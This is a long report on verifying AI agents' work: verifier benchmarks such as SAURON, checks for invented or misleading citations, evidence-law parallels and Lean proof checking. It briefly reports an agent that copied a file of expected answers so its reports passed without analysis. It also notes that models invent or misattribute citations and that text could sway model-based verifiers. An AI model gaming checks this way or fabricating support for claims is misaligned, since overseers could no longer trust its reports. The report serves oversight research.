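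| SAURON | State and trace | 21 | 44 | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | State | 43 | 78 | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 60 | 64 | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | Agent's response only | 131 | 557 | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 111 | 1,093 | 0.52 | $235 |

SAURON cost 23 percent less than Gandalf, a verifier that Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*. SAURON also had the highest F1 with each of the seven other models in the test. Agent-as-a-Judge did worst even though it had access to both sources, so access alone does not ensure good performance.

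Missed failures matter most to an overseer. Of the criteria SAURON passed, about 1.2 percent were unmet, compared with 9.4 percent for the judge that read only the agent's response. If people reviewed everything SAURON failed, they would inspect 31 percent of the criteria and leave errors in 0.8 percent, which is within the 1 percent limit in Ahuja's study.

Most of the criteria in that review would be real failures, because this agent failed so many. At the 5 percent failure rate used in earlier examples, the same verifier would catch about 49 failures per 1,000 criteria and raise 23 false alarms. People would then review only 7 percent of the criteria, and about two-thirds of those would be real failures. This assumes that SAURON's error rates stay the same on other work, which nobody has shown.

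Checking costs about 11.5 cents per criterion, or $460 a day for 4,000 claims. People would need 133 hours to review those claims at two minutes each. Using GPT-5.6 Luna instead cuts the cost to about $12 a day but triples the number of missed failures.

### Why the judge needs both the state and the trace

Autorubric's score of 0.65 reflects the limited information it was given more than how well models judge. When Dücker and colleagues gave it the full trace on a different set of personal-assistant tasks, it scored 0.93, close to Gandalf's 0.96 and at less than a fifth of the cost. That set contained more failures, which makes high scores easier to get, but access to the full trace is probably the main reason for the improvement.

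In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found a similar pattern when they gave the same judges a text with or without its source material. On one test of factual claims, where guessing would score 0.5, three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. The weakest judge with the source beat the strongest without it, although their prices differed by a factor of ten or more. In another experiment, giving the judge only the most relevant 11 percent of the source preserved 98 percent of its ability to find errors, which supports SAURON's use of small, targeted queries.

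Checking only the final state can also miss bad work. Scale AI describes an agent that had to write two financial risk reports but found the file of expected answers and copied them. The reports looked perfect and passed, and only the record of the agent's actions showed that it had done no analysis.

Sanayei and colleagues tested how well SAURON and Gandalf catch such problems, using 637 pairs of records. In each pair, they planted a fault in one record and left the other clean. They removed a tool call that the agent was supposed to make, added a false claim to its response, or deleted a value that a tool had reported saving. SAURON caught 97 percent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 percent of the clean records. Gandalf caught 52 percent with 43 percent false alarms, which is little better than guessing. With the trace added, Gandalf caught 74 percent with 7 percent false alarms.

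The comparison with the original Gandalf was unfair because many of the faults were visible only in the trace, which it didn't have. The versions with trace access make a fairer comparison, but one of their results looks odd. On pairs where somebody had altered a value in the state, Autorubric with the trace was wrong about almost all of them. It had no access to the state, so it should have treated both records alike. Something else must have differed between them, perhaps the wording of the criterion, so this category probably exaggerates SAURON's advantage.

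The trace also has to be detailed. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took cases that models had judged correctly from the full record and asked the same models to judge them again from a shortened one. When the shortened record showed several steps as a single action or hid delegated work, about 31 percent of the verdicts failed. When it left out earlier history, 20 percent failed. Restoring the missing material fixed 85.5 percent of the failures. The failures include cases where the model declined to give a verdict, which is often the right response to missing evidence. An overseer should still keep the full traces of any agents that the main agent delegates work to.

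### Which parts produce the gain

Sanayei and colleagues removed SAURON's components in turn and repeated the test on 860 criteria.

| Change | Effect on F1 | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | None |
| Whole trace supplied, instead of queries | +0.01 | Three times as high |
| No faithfulness checker | −0.03 | 34% lower |
| No mechanical checks, so a model checks every claim | None | 1% higher |
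| No checking of claims | −0.03 | 40% lower |
| Each criterion investigated separately | −0.01 | 63% higher |

Access to the trace matters most, but this test exaggerates its importance because 354 of the 860 cases came from the planted-fault experiment. All of the measured benefit of checking claims came from the faithfulness checker. Bounded queries and grouping mainly save money.

The mechanical checks made no difference to accuracy, partly because exact claims were rare in this test. They may still be worth keeping, because comparing two numbers gives the same result every time and an agent can't influence it with persuasive wording.

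A mechanical check cannot replace interpretation, however. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested whether 1,917 answers were grounded in the trace, once with a rule and once with a model that read the trace. The rule accepted 20.9 percent of the answers and the model accepted 6.4 percent. *AgentLTL* concludes that passing the rule is necessary but not sufficient, but its own figures contradict the claim that it is necessary. The two methods agreed on 77.6 percent of answers, which implies that only about 2.5 percent passed both, so most of the answers the model accepted had failed the rule. SAURON's approach of choosing the check to suit the claim seems safer than using either method to screen answers for the other.

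Most of SAURON's remaining errors concerned the meaning of the criteria. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 disagreements with the human grades in the main test and found that only three concerned the evidence. In 48 cases, SAURON had applied the criterion more strictly than the human graders did. For example, it failed a report that gave a billing date as "May 22" because the date in the criterion was May 22, 2026.

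People disagree about such things too. Two annotators graded every criterion and agreed on 95 percent, and a senior annotator settled the rest. If the senior annotator changed nothing else, the two annotators differed from the final grades about 2.5 percent of the time on average, the same rate as SAURON. Better evidence-gathering would therefore do little to raise SAURON's score on this test, but clearer criteria might.

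### Parallels with legal practice

The parallels to evidence law in this section are this report's own analysis, since Sanayei and colleagues do not draw on that law. A locator works much like an exhibit number or a page reference. Rule 56 of civil procedure, as published by Justia, requires a party who asserts a fact to cite "particular parts of materials in the record". The Third Circuit has held that courts need consider only the materials the parties cite. The First Circuit refused to do a litigant's work for her because it would take "precious judge-time" from people who had followed the rules.

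SAURON searches for evidence, which these courts refuse to do. The agent in the example cited nothing, so the investigator had to find the evidence itself. An overseer could follow the courts more closely by requiring agents to attach locators to their reports. Software could then go straight to the cited content, and the overseer could reserve wider searches for important claims.

The faithfulness checker isn't told which verdict the investigator is trying to support, so that can't colour its reading. Rule 615, in the U.S. House of Representatives print of the Federal Rules of Evidence, provides a similar safeguard by letting a party have witnesses kept out of the courtroom so that they cannot hear one another's testimony. Jurors are a less close match because they hear the lawyers' theories of the case, although they hear both sides. The rules keep other influences away from jurors, and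 Rule 606(b)(2) lets them testify after a verdict if improper outside information reached them.

The isolated checker can confirm that a passage supports a claim, but it never sees later events that contradict the passage. If the investigator overlooks such an event, SAURON may reach a wrong verdict from claims that are all true. An overseer could reduce this risk by asking a second investigator to act as an opponent and look for evidence against the proposed verdict.

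### Limits

All the main tests used one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, in simulated environments. The agent had not trained against SAURON, and Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written to sway a verifier could mislead the parts of SAURON that rely on a model. The faithfulness checker is a model and can accept an unsupported claim. Tests with planted faults also can't show how reliable SAURON would be if a developer used its verdicts as rewards in training.

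SAURON also assumes that the trace is accurate, so it depends on the protections against tampering in the previous section. Some evidence avoids this dependence. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) calls evidence "hard" if it can be accepted without trusting the agent's internal state, as when a test suite is rerun. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*. Their system must check the delivered work itself at least once before passing a final result, rather than rely on recorded tool calls alone.

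When SAURON runs out of time or money, it marks any undecided criterion as unmet and adds a note that evidence is missing. Sun and colleagues' system instead returns "unverified", and *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier for agents that operate computers, can also abstain. An overseer who uses SAURON should read the note, because an unchecked claim needs a different response from one that the record contradicts.

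The need for criteria written in advance may be the hardest limit to remove. People wrote about 26 for each task in the main test, and few users will do that for an ordinary request. Letting the agent choose the criteria would be risky, because the agent could reduce the job to passing the tests it was given. Sun and colleagues have a separate model derive the requirements from the user's request before it sees anything the agent did or said. On 36 programming tasks with a mix of good and bad attempts, their system ranked a good attempt first 30 times, compared with 24 for a method that used the same model to score the trace. The count includes ties for first place, so it overstates how often the system would pick a good attempt on its own.

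Even good criteria don't help much in checking the coding agent's last sentence, "I found no other problems." Sanayei and colleagues came closest to testing such a claim on TRAIL, a set of 148 traces in which people had marked the agents' real errors. SAURON checked each trace for 21 kinds of error and reported where any occurred. On the 31 software traces, it located 43 percent of the marked errors on average, and gave both the right place and the right kind for only 10 percent. It did better than the other verifiers, but an overseer who relied on it to confirm that nothing else was wrong would miss many errors.

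## Quotations and citations that can be checked against their source

The trace can confirm that the coding agent opened the library's manual, but the claim that time zones default to UTC depends on the manual's text. A quotation with a page reference saves the overseer from searching the whole manual for the relevant lines. Suppose the agent cites one page and quotes five words from it, "time zones default to UTC". The page reads:

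> On servers, time zones default to UTC. On desktop computers, the library uses the time zone that the user has set.

The overseer can run four checks. The table puts the cheapest at the top.

| Check | Question | Who or what does it | Result for the manual claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the source exist? | Software looks up the address | Pass: the page loads |
| Quotation | Do the quoted words occur in it? | Software searches the text | Pass: the words are there |
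| Support | Does the quoted passage bear out the claim? | A person or model reads the passage | Pass, if the reader sees only those five words |
| Fairness | Does the rest of the source change the picture? | A person or model reads more widely | Fail: desktops have a different default |

Running the checks in this order saves effort, because nobody has to read the source if the lookup or text search fails. Evidence law has rules aimed at some of the same faults. Nobody wrote those rules for AI systems, so the output formats drawn from them below are this report's own analysis.

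### Does the source exist?

To check a cited web page, software requests the address and tests whether anything loads. A dead link may mean that the model invented the address or that a real page has gone offline. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) use the Wayback Machine to distinguish the two. They count a dead address as invented if the archive has never saved a copy of the page.

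Researchers tested about 23,000 links that ten commercial systems supplied in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 5.4 to 18.5 percent of the links did not load, and 3.0 to 13.3 percent appeared to be invented. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7 percent of their links, against 4.8 percent for models with an ordinary search tool. But most of that gap comes from one Google agent. OpenAI's deep research agent invented 3.5 percent of its links, a smaller share than six of the eight simpler systems did.

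The true rates could be higher or lower than those Rao and colleagues report, although they describe theirs as lower bounds. The archive has never saved some real pages, and counting those as invented raises the rates.

A lookup can also fail when the source exists. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, at first overcounted invented citations more than tenfold because the software treated refused requests to a busy database as missing records. Publishers also often block automated requests. A sensible checker therefore records each citation as found, missing or unknown, and retries the unknown ones.

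Models can run this check on their own answers. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program called urlhealth, which tests a link and looks for archived copies, and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 4.9–16.0 percent to 0.1–0.8 percent, although in a separate count 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's links were still probably invented. A smaller model did much worse because it kept proposing links the program had already flagged.

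The experiment tested only whether links work. A model can pass by replacing a dead link with any live page on the topic, so a developer who rewards working links alone may get more citations to real but unhelpful pages. For the manual, the overseer should also have software compare version numbers, since a page about version 5 is poor evidence of how version 4 behaves.

### Do the quoted words occur in it?

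An early example of automatic quotation checking comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had AI models argue about the answers to questions on science-fiction stories, before judges who could not read the stories. The judges needed some protection against invented quotations, so the team built a simple checker:

1. The arguing model puts each quotation between a pair of tags.
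2. Software converts the quotation and the story to lower case and strips the punctuation from both.
3. It searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken string.
4. It marks the quotation as verified if it finds a match and unverified if it does not.
5. The judge sees these marks, with an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

If a model leaves out the tags, the software doesn't check the quotation, and the judge is supposed to treat it as unverified.

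The checker affected the AI judges' accuracy. They were less accurate when the models could argue but not quote, and most accurate when the models could only quote. However, the judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite the instruction not to. An overseer can prevent this by deleting any quotations that don't match the source before the judge sees them.

Software that checks quotations has to normalize the text before comparing it, because otherwise a line break or a curly apostrophe makes a genuine quotation fail. Too much normalization lets false quotations pass. For example, if the software strips plus and minus signs as punctuation, "UTC+5" and "UTC-5" both become "utc5". A plain string search will also find "supported" inside "unsupported". A checker for technical documents should keep signs and decimal points, and match only whole words.

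Courts also prefer a document's own words to somebody's account of them. The rules are in the House Judiciary Committee's print of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under Rule 1002, a party who wants to prove what a writing, recording or photograph contains must normally produce the original. A witness can't simply recite a contract from memory. The other rules keep this from becoming a burden:

- Rule 1001 treats an accurate printout of electronic data as an original.
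- Rule 1003 accepts a duplicate, such as a photocopy, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the copy would be unfair.
- Rule 1004 allows other evidence of the contents if the originals are lost or destroyed (unless the proponent acted in bad faith), if no court process can obtain them, if the opponent has the original and fails to produce it after notice, or if the document has little to do with a controlling issue.

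An agent's output could follow the same pattern. For any claim about what a document contains, the agent quotes the document and attaches a saved copy of the page, with its version, the date and a hash. The overseer accepts the copy unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. If the page has disappeared or is behind a paywall, the agent says so and labels its account as second-hand. The recorder that logs the agent's tool use, not the agent, should save the copy.

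### Does the passage support the claim?

Software can't tell by matching strings whether a source supports the claim it is cited for, and most of the measured errors are of this kind. Jeong had three models with publicly released weights answer unsolved biomedical research questions, using ten scientific databases. Of the 4,863 citations they gave, only about 35, or 0.7 percent, had invented identifiers. A model then read the title and abstract of each real source and judged whether it supported the claim. Of 4,649 real citations, 15.9 percent did not support it.

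One answer stated that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91 percent effective. The figure was roughly right and the answer named the right trial, but the identifier it cited led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Across the whole set, checking only that each cited source exists would have caught about 35 of some 775 faulty citations, or less than 5 percent.

The 15.9 percent is one AI judge's estimate. Another developer's AI judge put the rate at 10.6 percent, and people without biomedical training, who checked a small sample, also flagged fewer citations. Checking full papers instead of abstracts gave 16.1 percent on 149 citations, so relying on abstracts was probably not the main source of error.

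The failure rate depends more on how partial support is counted than on the choice of judge. In Jeong's breakdown by model, 37.4 percent of citations fully supported their claims and 46.7 percent partly supported them. (Elsewhere Jeong gives the partial share as 28.1 percent, which doesn't fit that breakdown.) Counting partial support as failure raises the failure rate from 15.9 to 62.6 percent.

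Answer keys can have the same fault. A model wrote reference answers for the benchmark. Nearly all the papers it cited existed, but about 74 percent did not support the claims attached to them. Jeong therefore graded the agents against checklists and did not treat the reference citations as correct.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured web citations in research reports by 14 models. The study's software extracts each sentence with its citation and fetches the cited page. An AI judge then decides whether the page is on the right topic and whether it supports the specific facts. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and 81 to 96 percent of pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77 percent of citations passed the factual check.

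Accuracy also fell as the models searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points, which the abstract gives as "approximately 42%". But at least 92 percent of links at every depth worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who clicked a few would have noticed nothing wrong.

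Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much material to keep track of. Part of the fall may also come from how their software assigns citations. When a passage ends with a citation, the software assigns it to all the uncited sentences before it. If models write longer passages after more searching, the judge will test more sentences against sources that weren't cited to support them.

### Where the errors enter

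Many research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers extract or summarize material from web pages, researchers turn it into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare each agent's output with the inputs that agent received, and distinguish four errors:

- a hallucination, meaning a statement that the agent's inputs do not support;
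- reliance on an input that had no citation;
- a supported statement that the agent leaves uncited;
- a statement with some citations but not all the ones it needs.

One study tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the error rate was 3.8 percent for extracts from single documents, 62.0 percent for summaries that combined several documents, and 70.8 percent for the researcher agents' notes. The orchestrator made errors in 30.9 percent of its sentences, yet it was the source of 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports. About 70 percent of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, and the rest were hallucinations.

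The orchestrator gets so much of the blame partly because many of the other agents' bad sentences never reach the report. The tracing method also works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent it finds at fault, so if a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the fact's citation, only the orchestrator's error counts.

Hirsch and colleagues then replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the sources those notes cited. On 50 questions, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent, and the share of citations that gave relevant support to their claims rose from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the first figure about as much and the second somewhat less. The standard errors are two to four points, so these gains are promising but not certain. They fit the reasoning behind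 Rule 1002, because an agent that works from the original text relies on one less paraphrase.

### Why the published rates differ

The studies seem to disagree about how often citations fail, but they count different things.

| Study | What it counts | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Web links from ten commercial systems | The page does not load and the archive has no copy | 3–13% |
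| Jeong | Biomedical identifiers from three models | The record does not exist | 0.7% |
| Jeong | Citations to real records | The abstract does not support the claim even partly | 11–16% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited sentences from 11 commercial models | The facts are contradicted, absent or uncertain | 23–61% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences needing a citation, in three open-source systems | The sentence has no citation that supports it | 41–93% |

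Jeong's models could copy identifiers from database results, which probably explains why they invented so few. The exception was a model that invented clinical-trial numbers from memory, which fits this explanation. A web address is easier to make up because a model can combine a familiar site with a plausible page title.

The treatment of partial matches could explain much of the gap between Jeong's results on support and those of Onweller and colleagues. Hirsch and colleagues also count sentences that should have had a citation but did not, which the other studies mostly leave out. The worst result in Hirsch and colleagues, 93 percent, comes from a system running on a much smaller model.

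In a second test by Rao and colleagues, with 168,021 links, the share of dead links also varied by subject, from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. An overseer who needs a rate for planning reviews should therefore measure it on the models and documents in use, with a written rule for claims that the source only partly supports. "Time zones default to UTC" shows why such a rule is useful, because the full sentence in the manual supports the claim for servers but not for desktops.

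### Is the passage fair to the whole source?

A quotation can be accurate and still give a false impression. Khan and colleagues saw this when a single model argued for a wrong answer and a human judge could question it. The model quoted passages that seemed to help its case and avoided those that would have refuted it. In 74 percent of the wrong judgements in this setup, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the model. If the model quotes no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether the model left it out or none exists.

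An opposing model can supply the missing passage, but only if it picks the right one. When two models argued against each other, poor choice of quotations by the model arguing for the correct answer contributed to 67 percent of the judges' errors.

Trial lawyers can use Rule 106 against a misleading excerpt. If one party introduces part of a statement, the rule as given in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Evid. 106* lets the opponent have other parts of it, or a separate statement, introduced as well if it would be unfair to consider the excerpt without them. The jury gets the addition immediately instead of waiting for the opponent's turn to present evidence.

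Since December 2023, the opponent can add the missing part even if it would otherwise be hearsay. Some courts had already reasoned that a party who misleads the jury with an excerpt gives up the right to object to the correction, according to a committee packet from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025). The federal rule now also covers unrecorded spoken statements. Pennsylvania Courts' *Rule 106. Remainder of or Related Writings or Recorded Statements* (2025) notes that the state's rule still covers only written or recorded ones.

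For an agent's output, the equivalent of Rule 106 would be to print each quotation with the sentences around it, and to let a second model add any other passage that changes how the quotation should be read. The addition should appear next to the quotation, because a reviewer may never open an appendix. It should also be short, because Rule 106 lets in only what fairness requires, and attaching ten pages to every quotation would make the quotations no easier to check.

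Part of the search for such passages can be automated. Software can retrieve every sentence in the manual that mentions time zones, and a model can then check whether any of them qualifies the quotation, as the sentence after it does in the example. But a chapter on installation might describe a change to the default without using the words "time zone", so the fairness check can't guarantee that nothing is missing.

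### Claims that rest on many records

The overseer can't check some claims by looking up a single passage. If the agent reports that most of 3,000 customer complaints concern dates, three vivid complaints about dates would be poor evidence of a majority.

Rule 1006 deals with the same problem in court by letting a party summarize voluminous records if the other parties can inspect the originals. Under the version of *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* in force since December 2024, a summary, chart or calculation can itself be evidence of what the records contain, whether or not anyone has introduced the records. The records must be admissible, and the judge can order the party offering the summary to bring them to court. In the redline in the American Association for Justice's *Summaries to Prove Content*, charts that only help the jury follow the case fall under a separate rule, Rule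 107.

An agent following this model would attach all 3,000 labeled complaints to its summary, along with the rule it used to classify them and a list of any it left out. The overseer could then recount the labels with software and read a random sample of complaints to check whether the labels are right. A chart that only illustrates the report should have a different heading from one that the overseer is meant to rely on.

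### A format for the manual claim

Put together, these requirements turn the agent's sentence about the manual into a short record:

> **Claim:** On servers, time zones default to UTC.
> **Source:** Library manual, version 4.2, "Time zones" page; saved copy and hash attached.
> **Quotation:** "On servers, time zones default to UTC."
> **Context:** "On desktop computers, the library uses the time zone that the user has set."
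> **Other passages found:** None in this version of the manual.
> **Not checked:** Whether the software behaves as the manual describes.

The claim is now narrower than the agent's original sentence and passes all four checks. The overseer can see at once that the date routine may need different treatment on desktops. The overseer can find out what the software does by running it on both kinds of machine without setting a time zone, which may be quicker than arguing about the manual.

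Readers may not want this much detail for every sentence. *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes news articles from data and links each claim to a line of code or a web source. Of 53 readers who compared its articles with human-written ones, 66 percent found the links helpful and 25 percent found them distracting, mainly because they were dense. It would probably be better to show the claim and quotation and keep the rest one click away.

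A separate check could trace 93 percent of the system's claims to supporting material, compared with 25 percent of those in the human-written articles. But the checker had the system's own records, while the journalists had not published theirs. Lin and colleagues stress that the figures measure whether claims can be traced, not whether they are true.

### Did the source influence the answer?

A source may support a claim even if the agent never relied on it. This hardly matters for the manual claim, because the page is equally good evidence if the agent found it afterwards. It matters more when the agent gives the source as its reason for a decision, or when the overseer suspects that a page the agent didn't cite influenced the answer.

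Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, test influence by removing one document at a time and generating the answer again. They score each document by how much the output changes:

> influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

Both changes are scored from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common). A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher.

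In Faizan and Alharthi's worked example, a small model was given ten documents and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered yes and cited the two right documents. By the influence test, only one of those two influenced the answer, but so did seven of the eight uncited documents. They suggest that pages about other American film-makers had pushed the model towards its answer.

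A less interesting explanation is that the test largely measured how readily a small model rewords its answer when its input changes. The average score was 0.97 and no score can exceed 1, so if the average covers all ten documents, the lowest score must have been roughly 0.7 or higher. In that case, removing any document, including the cited one labelled weak, changed most of the output. A better test would compare the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, which Faizan and Alharthi wanted to do but could not with their software.

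They also turned off the influence test for their main run of 7,405 questions because it needs about 11 answers per question instead of one, so their finding is based on a single example.

Removing documents one at a time has another weakness. If two pages both give the default as UTC, removing either may change nothing, even though removing both would change the agent's answer. Removing a page may also change nothing if the model already knew the default from its training. An overseer who needs to know whether the manual mattered could instead change the default given on the page and see whether the agent's answer changes with it.

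## Proofs, checkable certificates and training models to supply them

The coding agent claims that its new routine is correct for every valid date. It cannot support this claim with a quotation, but it could supply a checkable certificate, which is a proof or other data that let a simple program confirm the claim. Unlike a custodian's certification, which is only as reliable as the person who signs it, a checkable certificate is equally good whoever supplies it.

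### Answers that confirm themselves

RSA is a widely used encryption method whose security depends on how hard it is to factor very large numbers. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports using Claude to factor the 270-digit challenge number of that name and prints its two 135-digit factors. In *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Eisele (2026) reports that the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That equals roughly 1,100 graphics processors running for the full ten days.

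Checking the answer takes one multiplication, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does.

The multiplication confirms the factors however Weis and Claude found them, but it confirms nothing else about the work. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the processors were otherwise idle. Checking that, or the figure of 30 GPU-years, requires other evidence, such as a log. The multiplication also doesn't show that the two factors are prime, but software can test this quickly.

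Some certificates take more thought to design. Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. The overseer can check by division that 6 divides both numbers, but this doesn't show that 6 is the largest number that does. If the model adds that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84, the overseer can confirm that too. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so it can't be larger than 6.

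For many yes-or-no questions, only one of the answers has a known short certificate. In the logic problem 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true-or-false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. If the answer is yes, a satisfying choice is the certificate, and a program can test it against each condition in turn. No known kind of certificate is always short when the answer is no. Similarly, an agent that finds a fault in a program can supply an input on which the program fails, but an agent that reports no other problems has nothing comparable to supply.

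### How a proof checker works

A claim about unlimited cases needs a proof, and checking a long proof by hand is slow and error-prone. Proof checkers such as Lean do it by machine. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, explains that Lean's users write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and that a small trusted program called the kernel checks them. In outline:

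1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's language, using definitions from a shared library or adding new ones.
2. A person or model writes a proof, and may use any method to find it, including guesswork.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, many of which the author left implicit.
4. The kernel tests every step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails.
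5. The user asks Lean to list the proof's assumptions, in case the author has simply assumed a difficult part.

The prover's honesty doesn't matter, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof. The overseer has to trust the kernel, but the kernel is far smaller and simpler than the model that wrote the proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI used Lean in this way to support a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ possible choices of values. Better methods than trying them all have long existed, but the hypothesis said that every method needs time of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes the AI-generated result. OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent proportional to

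> n · log log n / √(log n)

The factor multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. Fortnow hadn't verified the proof himself when he posted two days after the announcement, but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

Formal proofs take extra work because the author can't skip the obvious parts. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example from a well-known proof about randomized algorithms. One step needs nᵏ to be smaller than 2ⁿ. On paper, people just say that this holds for large *n*. But if *k* is 2, it fails when *n* is 2, 3 or 4, so Lean requires a separate argument for short inputs. Another step shows that a simple combination of fast computations is itself fast. This is so obvious that an earlier post on the same proof didn't mention it, yet it is very complicated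 to formalize.

Models are quickly reducing this effort. Before the post appeared, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of the result that prompted it, and the post now suggests that readers might ignore the whole complaint.

### Is it the right theorem?

The kernel confirms that a formal statement is true, given its definitions, but not that the statement means what someone says it means in English. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) treats this as a bigger worry than bugs in Lean, since a person or model may translate a theorem wrongly and then prove something nobody intended.

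The problem resembles authentication, although the comparison is this report's, not the mathematical sources'. Somebody has to confirm that a Lean theorem offered as "the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis" is what the prover says it is. Unlike a judge with a disputed letter, this person already knows the contents are true, because the kernel has checked them.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*). The formal statement's bound on running time is slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper, but it still refutes the hypothesis. Anyone who relies on the stronger bound is relying on the paper's argument, which the Lean proof doesn't fully cover.

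Szeider also calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility for any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions). No computer could store an input large enough to reach that threshold. An overseer who took the theorem to mean "AI has found a faster way to solve 3-SAT problems" would have a valid proof, but that reading would be wrong for any problem people will actually solve.

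The length of a formal statement is a better guide to how much a person must check than the length of its proof. According to Liu, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 has about 17 million lines. Stating the hypothesis takes only a few lines because it concerns a function with a standard definition, so an expert can read the statement in minutes and let the kernel check the proof. OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow has a much shorter Lean proof, of about 230,000 lines, but critics dispute whether its formal statement captures the informal one. Statements about fluids need many definitions, and an error in any of them can change the theorem.

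A formal proof can also differ from the published argument it is supposed to confirm. Computational Complexity cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who raise this objection to one formalization. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still stands, but Lean hasn't confirmed the argument people will read, and they may copy a faulty step from it into other work.

### Proving the date claim

Suppose the agent's routine takes a date and returns the next day. The agent could offer this theorem:

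> For every year y, month m and day d, if valid(y, m, d), then next_day(y, m, d) is the next calendar date.

The overseer can leave the proof to the kernel but must read the definitions of "valid", "next_day" and "following date". Several mistakes there would make the proof worthless:

- The definition of "valid" contains a contradiction, so no date satisfies it. The theorem is then true of any routine, however bad.
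- The definition of a leap year is "divisible by 4", which wrongly includes 1900. If the routine makes the same mistake, the proof succeeds, and the program gives 29 February 1900 as the day after 28 February.
- The agent has proved the theorem about a copy of the routine in Lean's language, while the product runs a version in another language.
- The program is for Samoa, which skipped 30 December 2011 when it moved across the International Date Line. The date is valid in the general calendar but never occurred there.

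The overseer could expose the first two mistakes by checking that the definition accepts 29 February 2000 and rejects 29 February 1900 and 31 April. The overseer could deal with the third by having software generate the product's code from the version in the proof. Catching the Samoan problem requires someone who knows what the program is for.

The overseer may not need a proof for this routine. If the program accepts years 1 to 9999, there are 3,652,059 valid dates. A computer that checks one every ten microseconds against a trusted calendar library would finish in 37 seconds. The test record would then cover every case in the claim, rather than the usual sample.

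If the routine instead counts the days between two dates, there are more than 13 trillion pairs to test, and the same method would take over four years, so a proof is much more attractive. The agent can also combine the two methods. Suppose the next-day routine must work for any year. Because the calendar repeats every 400 years, the agent can prove that the routine treats every 400-year cycle alike and then test the 146,097 dates in one cycle.

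### Proof by questioning

A weak verifier can sometimes check a claim by questioning a much stronger prover. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof if it has two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it, always or with high probability.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it except with a small probability, whatever strategy the prover uses.

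For example, a model might say that two recordings differ, although the overseer hears no difference. The overseer secretly tosses a coin to choose a recording, plays it to the model and asks which one it was. The model answers correctly every time if it can tell them apart, but if the recordings are identical, it can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right.

With a new coin toss each time, the rounds are independent, so the probability of surviving *k* rounds by luck is

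> (1/2) × (1/2) × … × (1/2) = 2^(−k)

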